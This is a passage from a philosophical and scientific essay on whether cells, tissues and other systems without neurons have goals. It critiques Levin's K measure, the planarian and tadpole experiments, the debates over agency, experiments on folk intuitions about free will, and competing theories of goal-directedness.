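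They also offer the pattern as a reply to Fred Adams, who held that cognition requires states that can be false. The pattern represents a worm that doesn't exist, which they think partly meets this requirement. But if the pattern works as an instruction, it can be unfulfilled without being false, just as a shopping list isn't false because the trolley is still empty.

Planarians have neurons, which makes them an awkward example of a non-neural system, here as in the experiments on learned behaviour that survives decapitation. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* notes that drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine signalling can produce two-headed or headless worms, so the nerve cords left in a cut piece may help store the pattern.

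### Measuring search against luck

Chis-Ciure and Levin want a number that would let critics and enthusiasts compare very different systems. They treat a problem as a space of possible states, some of which are goals, and ask how much it costs to get to a goal. Their measure, K, compares the system with a random search:

K = log₁₀ (cost of random search / cost of the system's search)

A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means that it is ten times more efficient.

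Their first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium* moving 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths, towards an attractant. They estimate the time for an amoeba that wanders at random as the square of the distance divided by a motility coefficient of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives 250 to 333 minutes. They estimate that an amoeba that follows the gradient takes about 100 seconds. The ratio of the two times is between 150 and 200, so K is about 2.2 or 2.3.

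A different formula for the random walk would halve the ratio and lower K by only 0.3. Other choices, such as the assumed speed, matter more. Covering 100 micrometres in 100 seconds means crawling at 60 micrometres a minute, but *Dictyostelium* usually crawls at closer to 10. At that speed the trip takes ten minutes and K falls to about 1.5.

K also depends on where the researcher puts the attractant. Random wandering takes a hundred times longer to cover ten times the distance, while a directed crawl takes only ten times longer. Moving the attractant from 100 micrometres to a millimetre away would therefore raise K by one point without any change in the amoeba's ability. This seems to conflict with the claim that K automatically allows for the difficulty of the task.

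A more basic problem is that a sinking bead has a K well above the amoeba's. A silica bead two micrometres across sinks through water at about 2 micrometres per second, so it falls a millimetre in about eight minutes. By the same formula, random motion alone would take about 58 days to move it that far, which gives the bead a K of 4.

Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the random search must face the same physical constraints as the system, including gravity. The random bead should then sink too, which would make K 0. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide that gravity belongs to the bead's surroundings while the amoeba's response to the attractant belongs to the amoeba, and that decision settles which of the two is searching before anyone calculates K.

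### Sextillions of wrong answers

In the second example, an experiment published in 2019, Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept planarians in water containing barium chloride, which blocks certain ion channels. In about 83 per cent of the worms, the head disintegrated within three days. New growth appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that could tolerate barium. About 2,700 of the worm's roughly 138,000 annotated coding sequences had changed their activity.

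To calculate K, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten genes among the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, so K is about 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a very conservative estimate.

The number ten does most of the work. Nobody has shown that tolerance needs exactly ten changes, and the list of 2,700 shows which genes changed, not which ones mattered. Keeping all the other assumptions gives these results:

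| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

The random search also has to find the whole combination at once. If each correct change instead helped a little, and the stem cells kept and shared whatever helped, 100,000 cells trying 2,700 options would almost certainly find the next useful change in one round. Ten rounds would take twelve and a half days, which is less time than the real worm takes. Keeping what helps requires no foresight, and it is roughly how natural selection works.

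Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline. They rightly point out that researchers must state their assumptions to calculate K, and they see this as a virtue. K works best for comparing two systems on the same task, but the baseline then cancels out of the difference between their scores. That difference depends only on how long each system took, which researchers could measure without K.

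They also give the planarian a "predictive depth" of about 22,000 steps, compared with one for the amoeba. The planarian's figure comes from dividing six hours, the length of one phase in its stem cells' division cycle, by one second, so it isn't evidence that the worm predicts anything.

The barium experiment is more interesting without K. Planarians have presumably never encountered barium at this concentration, so the experiment comes close to a proper perturbation test. They may still have inherited a general response to disturbed ion levels, and testing a range of unrelated toxins could help reveal it. The tolerance disappears after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose then destroys the head within 24 hours. Researchers could time the second recovery. If it were much faster than the first, as when *Stentor* habituates again after a rest, the worm would have kept something from the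 first time it adapted.

### The charge that agency is empty

In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that talk of agency has done nothing for experimental biology. They criticize people who describe organisms as goal-directed and self-determining in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. If agency means that organisms adjust to their circumstances in ways that help them survive, DiFrisco and Gawne argue, biologists already explain it by feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection. If it means something more, they argue that it is a power of the whole organism that nobody can test.

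DiFrisco and Gawne use wound healing as an example. Biologists explain it by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue. Adding that the organism heals because it has the goal of healing doesn't help to predict when or how healing will fail. An experimenter also can't disturb the whole organism while leaving its parts alone, to test whether the whole or the parts are responsible. They accept that large-scale properties can influence small parts. For instance, a cell's voltage affects its ion channels, and the channels affect the voltage. They regard this as a complicated mechanism and see no need to credit the voltage with agency.

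They also say that behaviour alone can't show which goal a system has. Their example is death, which organisms reach from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so it would count as a goal by the standard of persistence and plasticity. This argument is weaker than the others. If someone removes one cause of an animal's death, its body doesn't compensate by bringing about another.

The wound-healing argument is harder to answer, but it applies less to claims about set points. These make a more specific prediction than a general appeal to the worm's agency does, namely that changing a particular variable will make the tissue build something else, as changing the voltage does in planarians.

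### Replies from Ball and Sultan

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. Ball argues that agency is something to be explained and doesn't compete with mechanisms as an explanation. We could describe photosynthesis entirely as light absorption and electron transfers, and melting ice in terms of hydrogen bonds, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis and melting aren't real. Ball grants that some writers have made the claims DiFrisco and Gawne attack, but says that others haven't.

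Ball also thinks that natural selection explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. It can explain why foxes chase hares, but not which way a hare will turn or whether a well-fed fox will bother to chase it, and whatever the fox does, someone can call it adaptive. DiFrisco and Gawne could agree and leave those questions to neuroscience, since they accept explanations by mechanism as well as by selection.

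Biologists agree on how to tell whether a leaf is photosynthesising, but not on how to tell whether a tissue is an agent. In Quanta Magazine, Ball accepts that no proper theory of agency exists yet. Henry Potter, who studies agency with Kevin Mitchell, says there that the main task is to develop ways of measuring its different dimensions. K is an attempt at such a measure, which is one reason its dependence on the baseline matters.

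Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood it. She and her colleagues regard agency as the outcome of physical processes, and she considers it a testable hypothesis that agency is widespread. DiFrisco and Gawne think it is circular to explain behaviour by a capacity to behave in ways that serve a goal, but Sultan denies using the idea this way. She and Ball have a good answer to the charge of mysticism. But if agency is only the thing to be explained, DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask what the term adds.

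Levin is better placed to take up that challenge, because he claims that the concept leads to discoveries. Levin and Resnik accept that every result has a physical mechanism. But they argue that these discoveries came from applying ideas about minds to tissues, and that researchers hadn't made them despite knowing the relevant properties of genes and proteins.

### Goals or control theory?

*The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* describes how Marsh and Beams used electrical signals in the 1940s and 1950s to control which end of a regenerating planarian became the head. This was long before Levin's framework, so the idea that electricity helps set the head-to-tail axis doesn't depend on thinking of the worm as an agent.

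Levin's group added the finding that the change persists, even in worms that look normal. Thinking of the pattern as a memory may well have prompted them to cut those worms again, but a researcher who thinks about stable states would have the same reason to cut them. DiFrisco and Gawne discuss a genetic switch with two stable states, which lets *E. coli* change from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. Anyone who knows such systems would want to find out whether a brief disturbance had left a lasting change.

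The tadpole experiment tested whether facial organs make fixed movements or correct errors, a distinction familiar to engineers. Levin says that by teleology he means the kind of thing cybernetics provides. DiFrisco and Gawne don't object to feedback, so if a goal is a set point with feedback, the two sides agree about more than their language suggests.

Levin, however, thinks researchers should use the tools of behavioural science, such as training, as well as control theory. But nobody trained the tadpoles' faces or the planarians' tissues in these experiments. His case would be stronger if researchers could condition a living cell, as models of gene networks predict is possible, because control theory alone gives less reason to try pairing two drugs and then giving one by itself.

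There is also no comparison group. Levin says his laboratory has been looking for stored patterns for about 25 years, and nobody knows what an equally able laboratory with a different vocabulary would have found in that time. A fairer test would be to have people from both camps write down their predictions before an experiment. The displaced faces of ivermectin-treated tadpoles and the planarian with three tips would be good cases to start with.

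Talk of goals can also mislead researchers. Bourrat and Barron recall that biologists once saw worker bees as the queen's servants, there to look after her young. This idea obscured a more complicated relationship, in which the workers collectively control the queen.

### From useful to real

Even if talk of goals did lead to the discoveries, it wouldn't follow that the tissue has goals. In 1824, for example, the engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the efficiency of an ideal heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. He did this while wrongly treating heat as a fluid that is never created or destroyed.

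Bourrat and Barron similarly argue that biologists learn a lot by asking what a gene is "trying" to do, without believing that it tries to do anything. To judge whether an entity is a good candidate for having goals, they ask whether it could keep itself going and reproduce if someone moved it at random within its normal surroundings. Most cells and organisms could, at least for a while, but most tissues couldn't. A skin graft, for example, dies unless it gets a blood supply. Bourrat and Barron therefore consider tissues poor candidates.

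A piece of planarian does much better by itself than a skin graft, because it can turn into a whole worm. But then the worm seems a better candidate for having the goal than the tissue. The tadpole's face is a clearer case of a part that can't survive on its own.

Levin and Resnik compare their critics to people who would explain a computer only by the equations for its electric currents and deny that algorithms exist. This is a good argument for describing tissues at a higher level, but it doesn't show that the description has to mention goals. A program that sorts a list is a real feature of a computer, yet few people think the computer wants the list sorted. Fulda sets a stricter standard, which is that a scientifically respectable account of agency must show that agency is indispensable to some explanation. The tadpole and planarian results don't meet this standard so far, because control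 theory and stable states also explain them. Defining a goal as whatever makes goal-based methods work would avoid the problem, but then the usefulness of those methods would be part of the definition and couldn't count as evidence for goals.

A successful result can still be evidence for the part of an idea that led to it. Carnot correctly concluded that an engine needs a difference in temperature, even though he thought of heat as a fluid. The assumption that led to the planarian results was that a worm can carry a lasting state that its anatomy doesn't reveal. The second round of cuts strongly supports that assumption, and the voltage measurements suggest where to look for the state. Experiments like the one with three tips are needed to determine whether the state is also a target that the worm works towards.

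## Why people resist the attribution

Levin thinks much of the opposition to his claims about cells and tissues has little to do with the experiments. He attributes it to an attitude he calls teleophobia, which he defines on the Levin Lab page as an unwarranted fear of crediting a system with too much agency, together with a lack of concern about crediting it with too little. Calling critics teleophobic doesn't show that they are wrong, because the definition requires their fear to be unwarranted, and someone has to show that first.

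Levin suspects that many people expect to find something other than physics and chemistry beneath a real mind, though few would admit it. When researchers find only chemistry beneath a cell's behaviour, these people conclude that the cell has no mind. In his Noema essay, Levin imagines people who discover computer chips and wires under their own skin. Most would be upset, and some would feel robbed of something essential. These people already know they have a rich inner life, so Levin asks why they wouldn't conclude that chips and wires can support one.

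He also complains that people move the standards. In AI research, people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, and Levin thinks they treat cells the same way once someone finds the mechanism. But there can be good reasons to move a standard. Hofstadter, who coined the word "sphexish", guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and chess was all it could play. It was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, because a machine could evidently excel at chess without it. Someone who stops calling a cell's trace a memory needs a similar discovery, such as that the trace does nothing for the cell, and not just the discovery that it consists of phosphate groups.

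Levin's last suggestion is that people readily notice intelligence in a hunting cat but not in an organ that regulates body chemistry, because human eyes and ears evolved to follow medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds. He thinks that if people could feel their blood chemistry as directly as they see movement, they would easily recognise the pancreas as intelligent.

Some evidence supports the claim about speed. In 2007 the psychologists Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner reported that people credit animals, robots and cartoon figures with more thought and intention when they move at roughly human speed than when they move much faster or slower. The claim about the pancreas is less convincing, because people can feel themselves shiver when they are cold and breathe harder on the stairs, and few regard either as intelligent behaviour.

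### Complaints from opposite sides

Levin says molecular biologists tend to like his engineering language and dislike his mental terms. Some consider his views an extreme form of animism, the belief that things such as rivers and stones have spirits. They worry that he applies mental words to things we can already describe well in terms of mechanisms. Levin says his framework doesn't do this, but their worry is understandable, since he is willing to credit a bowling ball with a tiny goal.

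Organicists, who stress the organism as a whole, tend by contrast to like the idea that cells and tissues have minds of some kind. But they want a sharp line between living things and machines, and Levin puts both on one continuum. They fear that an engineer's view of life will diminish its moral worth. This fear is about the consequences of accepting the continuum, so it isn't evidence against the continuum itself.

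Opposition from both sides doesn't show that Levin is right, either. If someone says a meeting starts at four, people who think it starts at three or five will disagree, whether or not the person is right.

Levin thinks both camps make the same mistake of assuming that only one description of a living thing can be correct. He says an orthopaedic surgeon should treat the body as a machine, and a psychotherapist shouldn't. This works well because the surgeon and the therapist are trying to do different things for the patient. It is less helpful when two descriptions lead to different predictions, as they do for the planarian piece with three tips, because the predictions can't both be right.

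### The planet Erta

Psychologists can test whether people expect something non-physical beneath a real mind. The closest experiments concern human free will, not cells. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, asked students at Georgia State University about Erta, an imaginary planet whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us. Some students read that Ertan neuroscientists had traced every decision to chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain, and those to genes and the physical environment. Others read that Ertan psychologists had traced every decision to thoughts, desires and plans, and those to genes and upbringing. In both versions, earlier events completely cause everything an Ertan does.

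| What causes the Ertans' decisions | Students who said Ertans can act of their own free will | Students who said Ertans deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and neural processes | 4 of 22 (18%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 18 of 25 (72%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |

These figures come from 49 students who had never taken a college philosophy course and who passed a comprehension check on the story. About a third of those who read the neural version failed the check, and three-quarters of these said that the Ertans have free will. Including them would raise the neural version's figure for free will from 18 to about 37 per cent, still far below the figure for the psychological version.

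Those students often explained that the Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes can't explain everything we do. They attributed free will to the Ertans by rejecting the chemical explanation of their behavior, whereas most of the students who accepted that explanation denied that the Ertans had free will. Both groups seem to have assumed that such an explanation would rule out free will. The "that's just physics" objection relies on a very similar hidden premise.

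Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran reported in 2007 that most people in a small sample thought free will and responsibility would be threatened if neural and chemical states completely caused our decisions, but most didn't think so if the causes were thoughts and desires. FORRT's *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, and counts it as successful.

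### Does the mechanism bypass the mind?

The students objected to more than the idea that earlier events fix what people do. *Free will and responsibility* (Nahmias, 2012) describes an experiment in which people read a story about a supercomputer that can predict the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it correctly predicts that he will rob a bank. Of the readers, 76 per cent judged that Jeremy has free will and 83 per cent that he is morally responsible.

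Nahmias and Dylan Murray think that people deny free will when they believe a mechanism bypasses the mind, so that a person's beliefs, desires and decisions make no difference to what the person does. Determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, doesn't imply this. If Jeremy robs the bank because he wants money, that desire makes a difference even if something else caused it. In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2012), Murray and Nahmias report that the vast majority of people who understand determinism think it leaves room for free will.

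People's views about free will could also shape their answers about bypassing, rather than the other way around. Some people may already believe that a decision fully caused by earlier events isn't a real decision. These people would say that the Ertans' decisions don't affect what they do, because they don't think the Ertans make any. They would have understood the story and rejected free will for the traditional philosophical reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change people's minds about bypassing and see whether their answers about free will change too.

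People could infer bypassing from the neural story without believing in magic. Nahmias's simpler explanation is that nobody has yet explained how thoughts could be brain processes in a way most people can follow. If the brain does everything, and people can't see how the mind could be the brain, the mind seems to have nothing left to do. He predicts that neuroscience will seem less threatening as such explanations improve.

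Another experiment supports Nahmias over Levin. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson describe telling people about a technology that could read everyone's thoughts and decisions perfectly from their brains. If people believed that a real decision needs something beyond the brain, they should have said that the technology was impossible or that it would show there was no free will. Neither was the majority view. The difference from Erta may be that this story mentions thoughts and decisions as well as brain activity, so readers don't have to wonder whether thoughts are still involved.

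The way scientists present a finding also matters a good deal. Nahmias's *Is Free Will an Illusion?* reports a pilot study in which 152 people read about the same imaginary brain-scanning experiment. One group saw a headline saying that free will is an illusion, and read a scientist's comparison of conscious experience to watching a play. The other group saw a headline saying that neuroscientists had discovered how free will works. In the first group, 63 per cent saw evidence against free will, compared with 16 per cent in the second. Nahmias acknowledges that readers may simply believe what scientists tell them, but many evidently didn't think the brain scans settled the question.

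A similar thing could happen with cells, although none of these people was judging one. The chemical account of habituation in *Stentor* mentions calcium, an enzyme and phosphate groups but not memory, so a reader may think that the chemistry has replaced the memory. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of biologists the same results. One group would read only that the enzyme tags the receptors, and the other that the tags are how the cell stores the effect of earlier taps. If only the second group said that *Stentor* remembers, the wording would explain much of the resistance to saying so.

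People also treat some explanations as if accepting one meant rejecting the other. In 2013 Jesse Preston, Ryan Ritter and Justin Hepler reported two experiments in which belief in the soul fell when people read about strong neuroscientific explanations of the mind, and rose when they read about what neuroscience couldn't yet explain. This is fairly reasonable, because many people think the soul does some of the things that neuroscientists attribute to the brain. But sometimes both explanations are true. If a car stops because of engine trouble and a mechanic finds that a cracked hose caused it, the car still had engine trouble. People make a mistake about memory when they think that finding its mechanism shows there was no memory.

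### Goals where there are none

Plenty of evidence also points to the opposite bias. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it purely in terms of shapes. The others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid. The students weren't entirely mistaken, because Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes in ways that suggested a story, but the triangles had no goals.

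The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that children often prefer explanations by purpose, even for rocks. When asked why some rocks are pointy, many seven- and eight-year-olds chose a purpose, such as letting animals scratch themselves. Adults mostly reject such explanations, but less reliably when they are rushed. In 2013 Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations such as "germs mutate in order to become drug resistant". Scientists who had only about three seconds per sentence accepted more false explanations than those who could take their time. Overall, the scientists did no better than humanities scholars.

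Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, gives the example of stones in Death Valley, California, that light winds move when thin sheets of ice melt beneath them. The stones leave long, nearly straight tracks, as though they had chosen the shortest route. Varella argues that people evolved to be oversensitive to signs of agency because this kept their ancestors out of danger. Running away from a rustling bush does little harm if it was only the wind, but ignoring a leopard could be fatal.

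So people can err in either direction, and the direction seems to depend partly on what they are shown. Rogers's film of the neutrophil, like Heider and Simmel's film, shows one shape following another at a speed the eye can track, and someone who has seen only the film may credit the cell with too much. A diagram of the receptors and lipids inside the same cell is more like the neural version of Erta, and may lead someone who has seen nothing else to credit the cell with too little.

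These experiments can't show which of the two people is right. Kelemen could count an answer as a mistake because everyone agrees that rocks aren't pointy for the benefit of animals. There is no such agreement about what a neutrophil is doing, so nobody can yet score answers about it.

### Reasons for caution

Explaining why people hold a view doesn't show that it is false. Levin's critics could be right about tissues even if he is right about teleophobia, and he could be right about tissues even though people are prone to see purposes everywhere. Some of the critics' reasons also have nothing to do with expecting magic. DiFrisco and Gawne, for example, think feedback mechanisms and natural selection already explain what agency is supposed to explain.

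The best-known rule against over-attribution is Morgan's Canon. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony push his head between the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, then gradually drop the movements that didn't work over the following weeks. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

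Morgan's Canon ranks mental faculties, and chemistry isn't one of them, so the Canon gives no reason to prefer chemistry to goals, though people sometimes treat it as one. If a chemical explanation always counted as the lower one, the rule would forbid attributing minds even to people. Under the Canon, we should assume that *Stentor* habituates before assuming that it expects the next tap, but we needn't deny that the cell has a memory. Morgan later added that the rule allows attributing a higher faculty to an animal when there is independent evidence for it.

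The Canon guards against over-attribution but not under-attribution, which is roughly Levin's complaint. Its defenders can answer that people tend to over-attribute, so a rule that pushes the other way makes them more accurate. Heider and Simmel's result supports this answer for someone watching an animal move, but the Erta results suggest that the rule may be the wrong correction for someone reading about an enzyme.

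Biologists also have historical reasons for caution. Vitalists thought they had explained development when they had only named a force. Saying that a tissue "has the goal of making a normal face" could explain just as little, unless the speaker can specify a set point and how to change it.

Goal language has also led biologists to false beliefs, such as that worker bees serve their queen. Bourrat and Barron give another example. In the 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals restrain their own breeding for the good of the group, so that it doesn't run out of food. Critics replied that this ignored what happens to individuals. Animals that didn't hold back would leave more offspring than those that did, so restraint would tend to die out.

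Swifts usually raise about as many chicks as they can, even though a brood of only two or three looks like restraint for the sake of other swifts. The ornithologist Christopher Perrins tested this by adding chicks to some nests. Pairs with four chicks successfully raised fewer than pairs with three, because they couldn't feed them all.

Wynne-Edwards's mistake was to attribute a goal to the group without showing how natural selection could have produced it. Goal language also helped biologists correct this mistake. According to the "gene's-eye view", which became popular soon afterwards, biologists can often predict how animals will behave by asking what a gene would do if it were trying to spread copies of itself.

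Some philosophers think that even the gene's-eye view is risky. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) recounts how Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia" for thinking this way. Dennett called the phrase brilliant propaganda against a useful habit of thought, and complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no illuminating examples or extended argument. Wynne-Edwards would have been a fair example of the danger, though the same habit also helped correct his error.

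### Which mistake costs more?

Levin writes that underestimating agency is as bad as overestimating it. Bourrat and Barron accept part of his argument but reply that teleophilia, the habit of overestimating agency, is at least as counterproductive. Neither side has measured how much harm either habit does.

Levin uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule, to show what people can miss when they look only at the lowest level. Small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid, and it is possible to build a computer out of streams of them. Someone who thought only about single squares could predict every step but would be unlikely to think of building that computer. This is a good example of what people miss by ignoring a pattern, but a glider doesn't steer around anything in its way, so the example doesn't show what they would miss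 by ignoring an agent.

How much a mistake matters also depends on what someone is deciding. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a tissue can learn. Testing this would take three months, and missing a real ability would set the field back by five years. If the researcher runs the test, the expected waste is 90 per cent of three months, or 2.7 months. If the researcher doesn't, the expected loss is 10 per cent of 60 months, or six months, so the test is worth running even though the idea is probably false.

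This doesn't mean the researcher should tell anyone that the tissue learns, since it probably doesn't. Levin's claim is therefore more plausible as advice about which experiments to try than about what to believe. For choosing experiments, it may even be too cautious, because missing a discovery can be much worse than running a test that fails.

False attributions can also waste much of other people's time. In the 1960s McConnell reported that planarians learned faster after eating trained planarians, as if the memory had been transferred. Other scientists tried to transfer memories between rats by injecting extracts from the brains of trained animals. Twenty-three of them jointly reported in 1966 that they had found no such transfer.

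Failing to recognise a capacity can be far worse when it is the capacity to feel pain. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed newborns couldn't feel pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had smaller stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. Even a modest chance that the babies could suffer would have been a good reason to give them pain relief where this was safe. Mistakenly denying that a patch of skin has the goal of closing a wound might delay a treatment, but it wouldn't wrong the skin unless the skin could feel something.

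## Which systems without neurons count as agents?

Whether the neutrophil in Rogers's film is an agent depends partly on what the word means. Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent:

- A minimal agent does things, and doesn't just have things happen to it. A rat that moves its own paw towards a lever is doing something, but not if a scientist moves the paw.
- An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
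- A rational agent, as economists use the term, chooses consistently. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

A neutrophil is clearly a minimal agent. Because it turns when the bacterium it is chasing turns, it is also an intelligent agent, though so is a thermostat. A researcher could test whether a neutrophil is a rational agent by offering it pairs of attractants and checking whether it ever prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hardly anyone thinks a neutrophil is an intentional agent.

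Biologists who call organisms agents usually want to say something about organisms that isn't true of their parts. Okasha points out that none of the four concepts separates organisms from their parts, because the immune system also senses and responds. The missing feature seems to be autonomy, since an organism controls its own activities in a way that its liver doesn't.

Okasha also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the advice to treat them as if they were. Gardner (2019) defends the advice in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. Biologists' models let a population contain fractions of a rabbit, which is impossible in reality, but biologists accept this if the predictions are good. Similarly, a biologist can treat an organism as an agent by asking which version of a trait would best serve its goal, then checking the answer against real organisms.

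Gardner applies this to white blood cells. We can regard a cell that engulfs a bacterium as an agent with its own goal, roughly to spread copies of its genes, or as part of the body's response to infection. The cells of a body are genetically almost identical, so what is best for the cell is also best for the body, and both views predict the same behaviour. Gardner therefore sees no need to choose between them. Treating the cell as if it had a goal works for making predictions, but it leaves open whether the cell in Rogers's film really has one.

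### A history of selection

Larry Wright gave an account of what organs are for, and the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied it more closely to natural selection. Roughly, they hold that a trait is for whatever it did in the organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour it. On this view, neutrophils are for fighting infection because doing so kept earlier animals alive, and that is still what they are for when they fail. A marble's return to the middle of its bowl isn't for anything, because marbles have no ancestors.

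The best-known objection comes from a story the philosopher Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by chance turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp and goes home. It has no ancestors, so if functions require a history of selection, its heart isn't for pumping blood. If goals also require that history, the copy isn't trying to get home.

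Millikan and Neander accept that the copy's organs have no functions, but reply that their theory is about real organisms and that nothing like the copy has ever existed. This defence is reasonable for a theory of functions but less convincing for goals, because Davidson and the copy would behave the same way in a perturbation test, both finding another way home if someone blocked the path.

Levin's laboratory works with xenobots, which are a little like the copy. They are clumps of frog embryo skin cells that move about on their own, though none of their ancestors lived that way. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, Levin asks where the goals of such things come from. McShea, a biologist at Duke University, replies that natural selection builds general abilities that organisms can use in new situations. For example, two people who have never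 moved a couch can still get one upstairs because they can tell when working together is going well.

McShea's answer explains how xenobots can do new things, but not what those things are for. The skin of a frog embryo has tiny beating hairs, called cilia, that sweep water and mucus over its surface. In some xenobots, similar cilia push the clump of cells along. According to the selection theory, the cilia are still only for sweeping, so if the xenobot has a goal of getting anywhere, that goal didn't come from natural selection.

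### Organisms that maintain themselves

Álvaro Moreno and the philosopher Matteo Mossio look at how an organism works now instead of at its ancestors. In a living cell, the membrane holds the enzymes together and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane, so together they keep the cell going. Moreno and Mossio hold that the goal of such a system is to maintain this organisation. They count it as an agent if some of its parts help to do this by regulating how it interacts with its surroundings, as a bacterium's flagella do. By this standard, Davidson's copy is an agent as soon as it exists. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because people build and repair it. Fulda calls the goals of such machines derivative.

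On this account, the heart beats because beating keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart beating. This circularity is harmless because every cause still comes before its effect. For example, this morning's heartbeats delivered oxygen that kept the heart muscle alive to beat this afternoon.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it. Moreno and Mossio exclude flames because a flame, unlike a cell, doesn't consist of several parts that produce one another. It isn't obvious why this difference should determine which of them has a goal.

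Fulda objects that if a system's goals are whatever it must achieve to go on existing, as the account holds, then any system that fails should cease to exist. But a lizard can miss an insect and survive. Pacific salmon are a harder case. They stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die. Spawning is as clear a goal as any fish has, but it doesn't keep the salmon alive. Defenders can reply that parents and offspring form one self-maintaining system, but then the goal seems to belong to the family line rather than to the individual salmon.

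Fulda compares this account with Denis Walsh's, which describes how an agent behaves but includes little about what it is made of. On Walsh's view, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach by choosing responses from its repertoire that suit the opportunities around it. Glucose is an opportunity for a bacterium because the bacterium can feed on it. Walsh's account is openly circular, since it defines goals, repertoires and opportunities in terms of one another.

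Fulda thinks the circularity is acceptable, because physicists also define viscosity together with other large-scale properties of fluids. Honey and milk are both viscous, and nobody can say how many molecules make a viscous fluid. But physicists can measure honey's viscosity by dropping a ball into it and timing its fall, and nobody has an equally good way to measure agency. Fulda proposes using Walsh's account to explain what agency is and Moreno and Mossio's to explain what physical organisation produces it.

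### Guidance from outside

McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of goal-directedness outside the thing that has the goal. They appeal to fields, which Bourrat and Barron describe as physical structures that extend through space and have a value at each point. On this account, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it back when it strays. For example, a chemical gradient redirects a bacterium wherever it drifts, so the bacterium can reach the chemical's source from many starting points without storing any picture of it.

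On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, McShea extends this idea to people. A large-scale pattern of brain activity could act as a field that governs the smaller events involved in thinking, moving and talking. This would help explain how someone can feel around in the dark for matches that aren't there, since a pattern in the person's brain can guide the search without the matches.

Gravity is also a field, which creates a problem for McShea and Babcock's account. A dropped stone ends up on the ground wherever it starts and whichever way the wind blows it, and a cork drifts downstream from anywhere in a river. McShea and Babcock could accept that the stone and the cork are goal-directed to some tiny degree, or they could require that an object actively respond to the field. The second reply seems better because it distinguishes the cork from a duck, which can swim across the current or against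 it.

In a related criticism, Levin and Resnik say that fields are useful but that researchers still need to know how cells interpret them. A glucose gradient that attracts bacteria has little effect on plastic beads of the same size, so the difference must lie in the bacteria. The field explains less as the explanation relies more on what is inside the bacterium.

### Stances and tools

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it is built to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat a thing as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be sensible for it to do, as people do when they play chess against a computer and assume it wants to win. Dennett thought that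 if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system does, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

In Levin's version, a system has a goal if goal-based tools, such as those of control theory, work well for controlling it as well as predicting it. In the conversation with McShea and Babcock, he says more specifically that we are entitled to say something has a goal if changing the goal is a more efficient way to change what it does than rewiring it. A thermostat qualifies because we can change the temperature it maintains by turning its dial.

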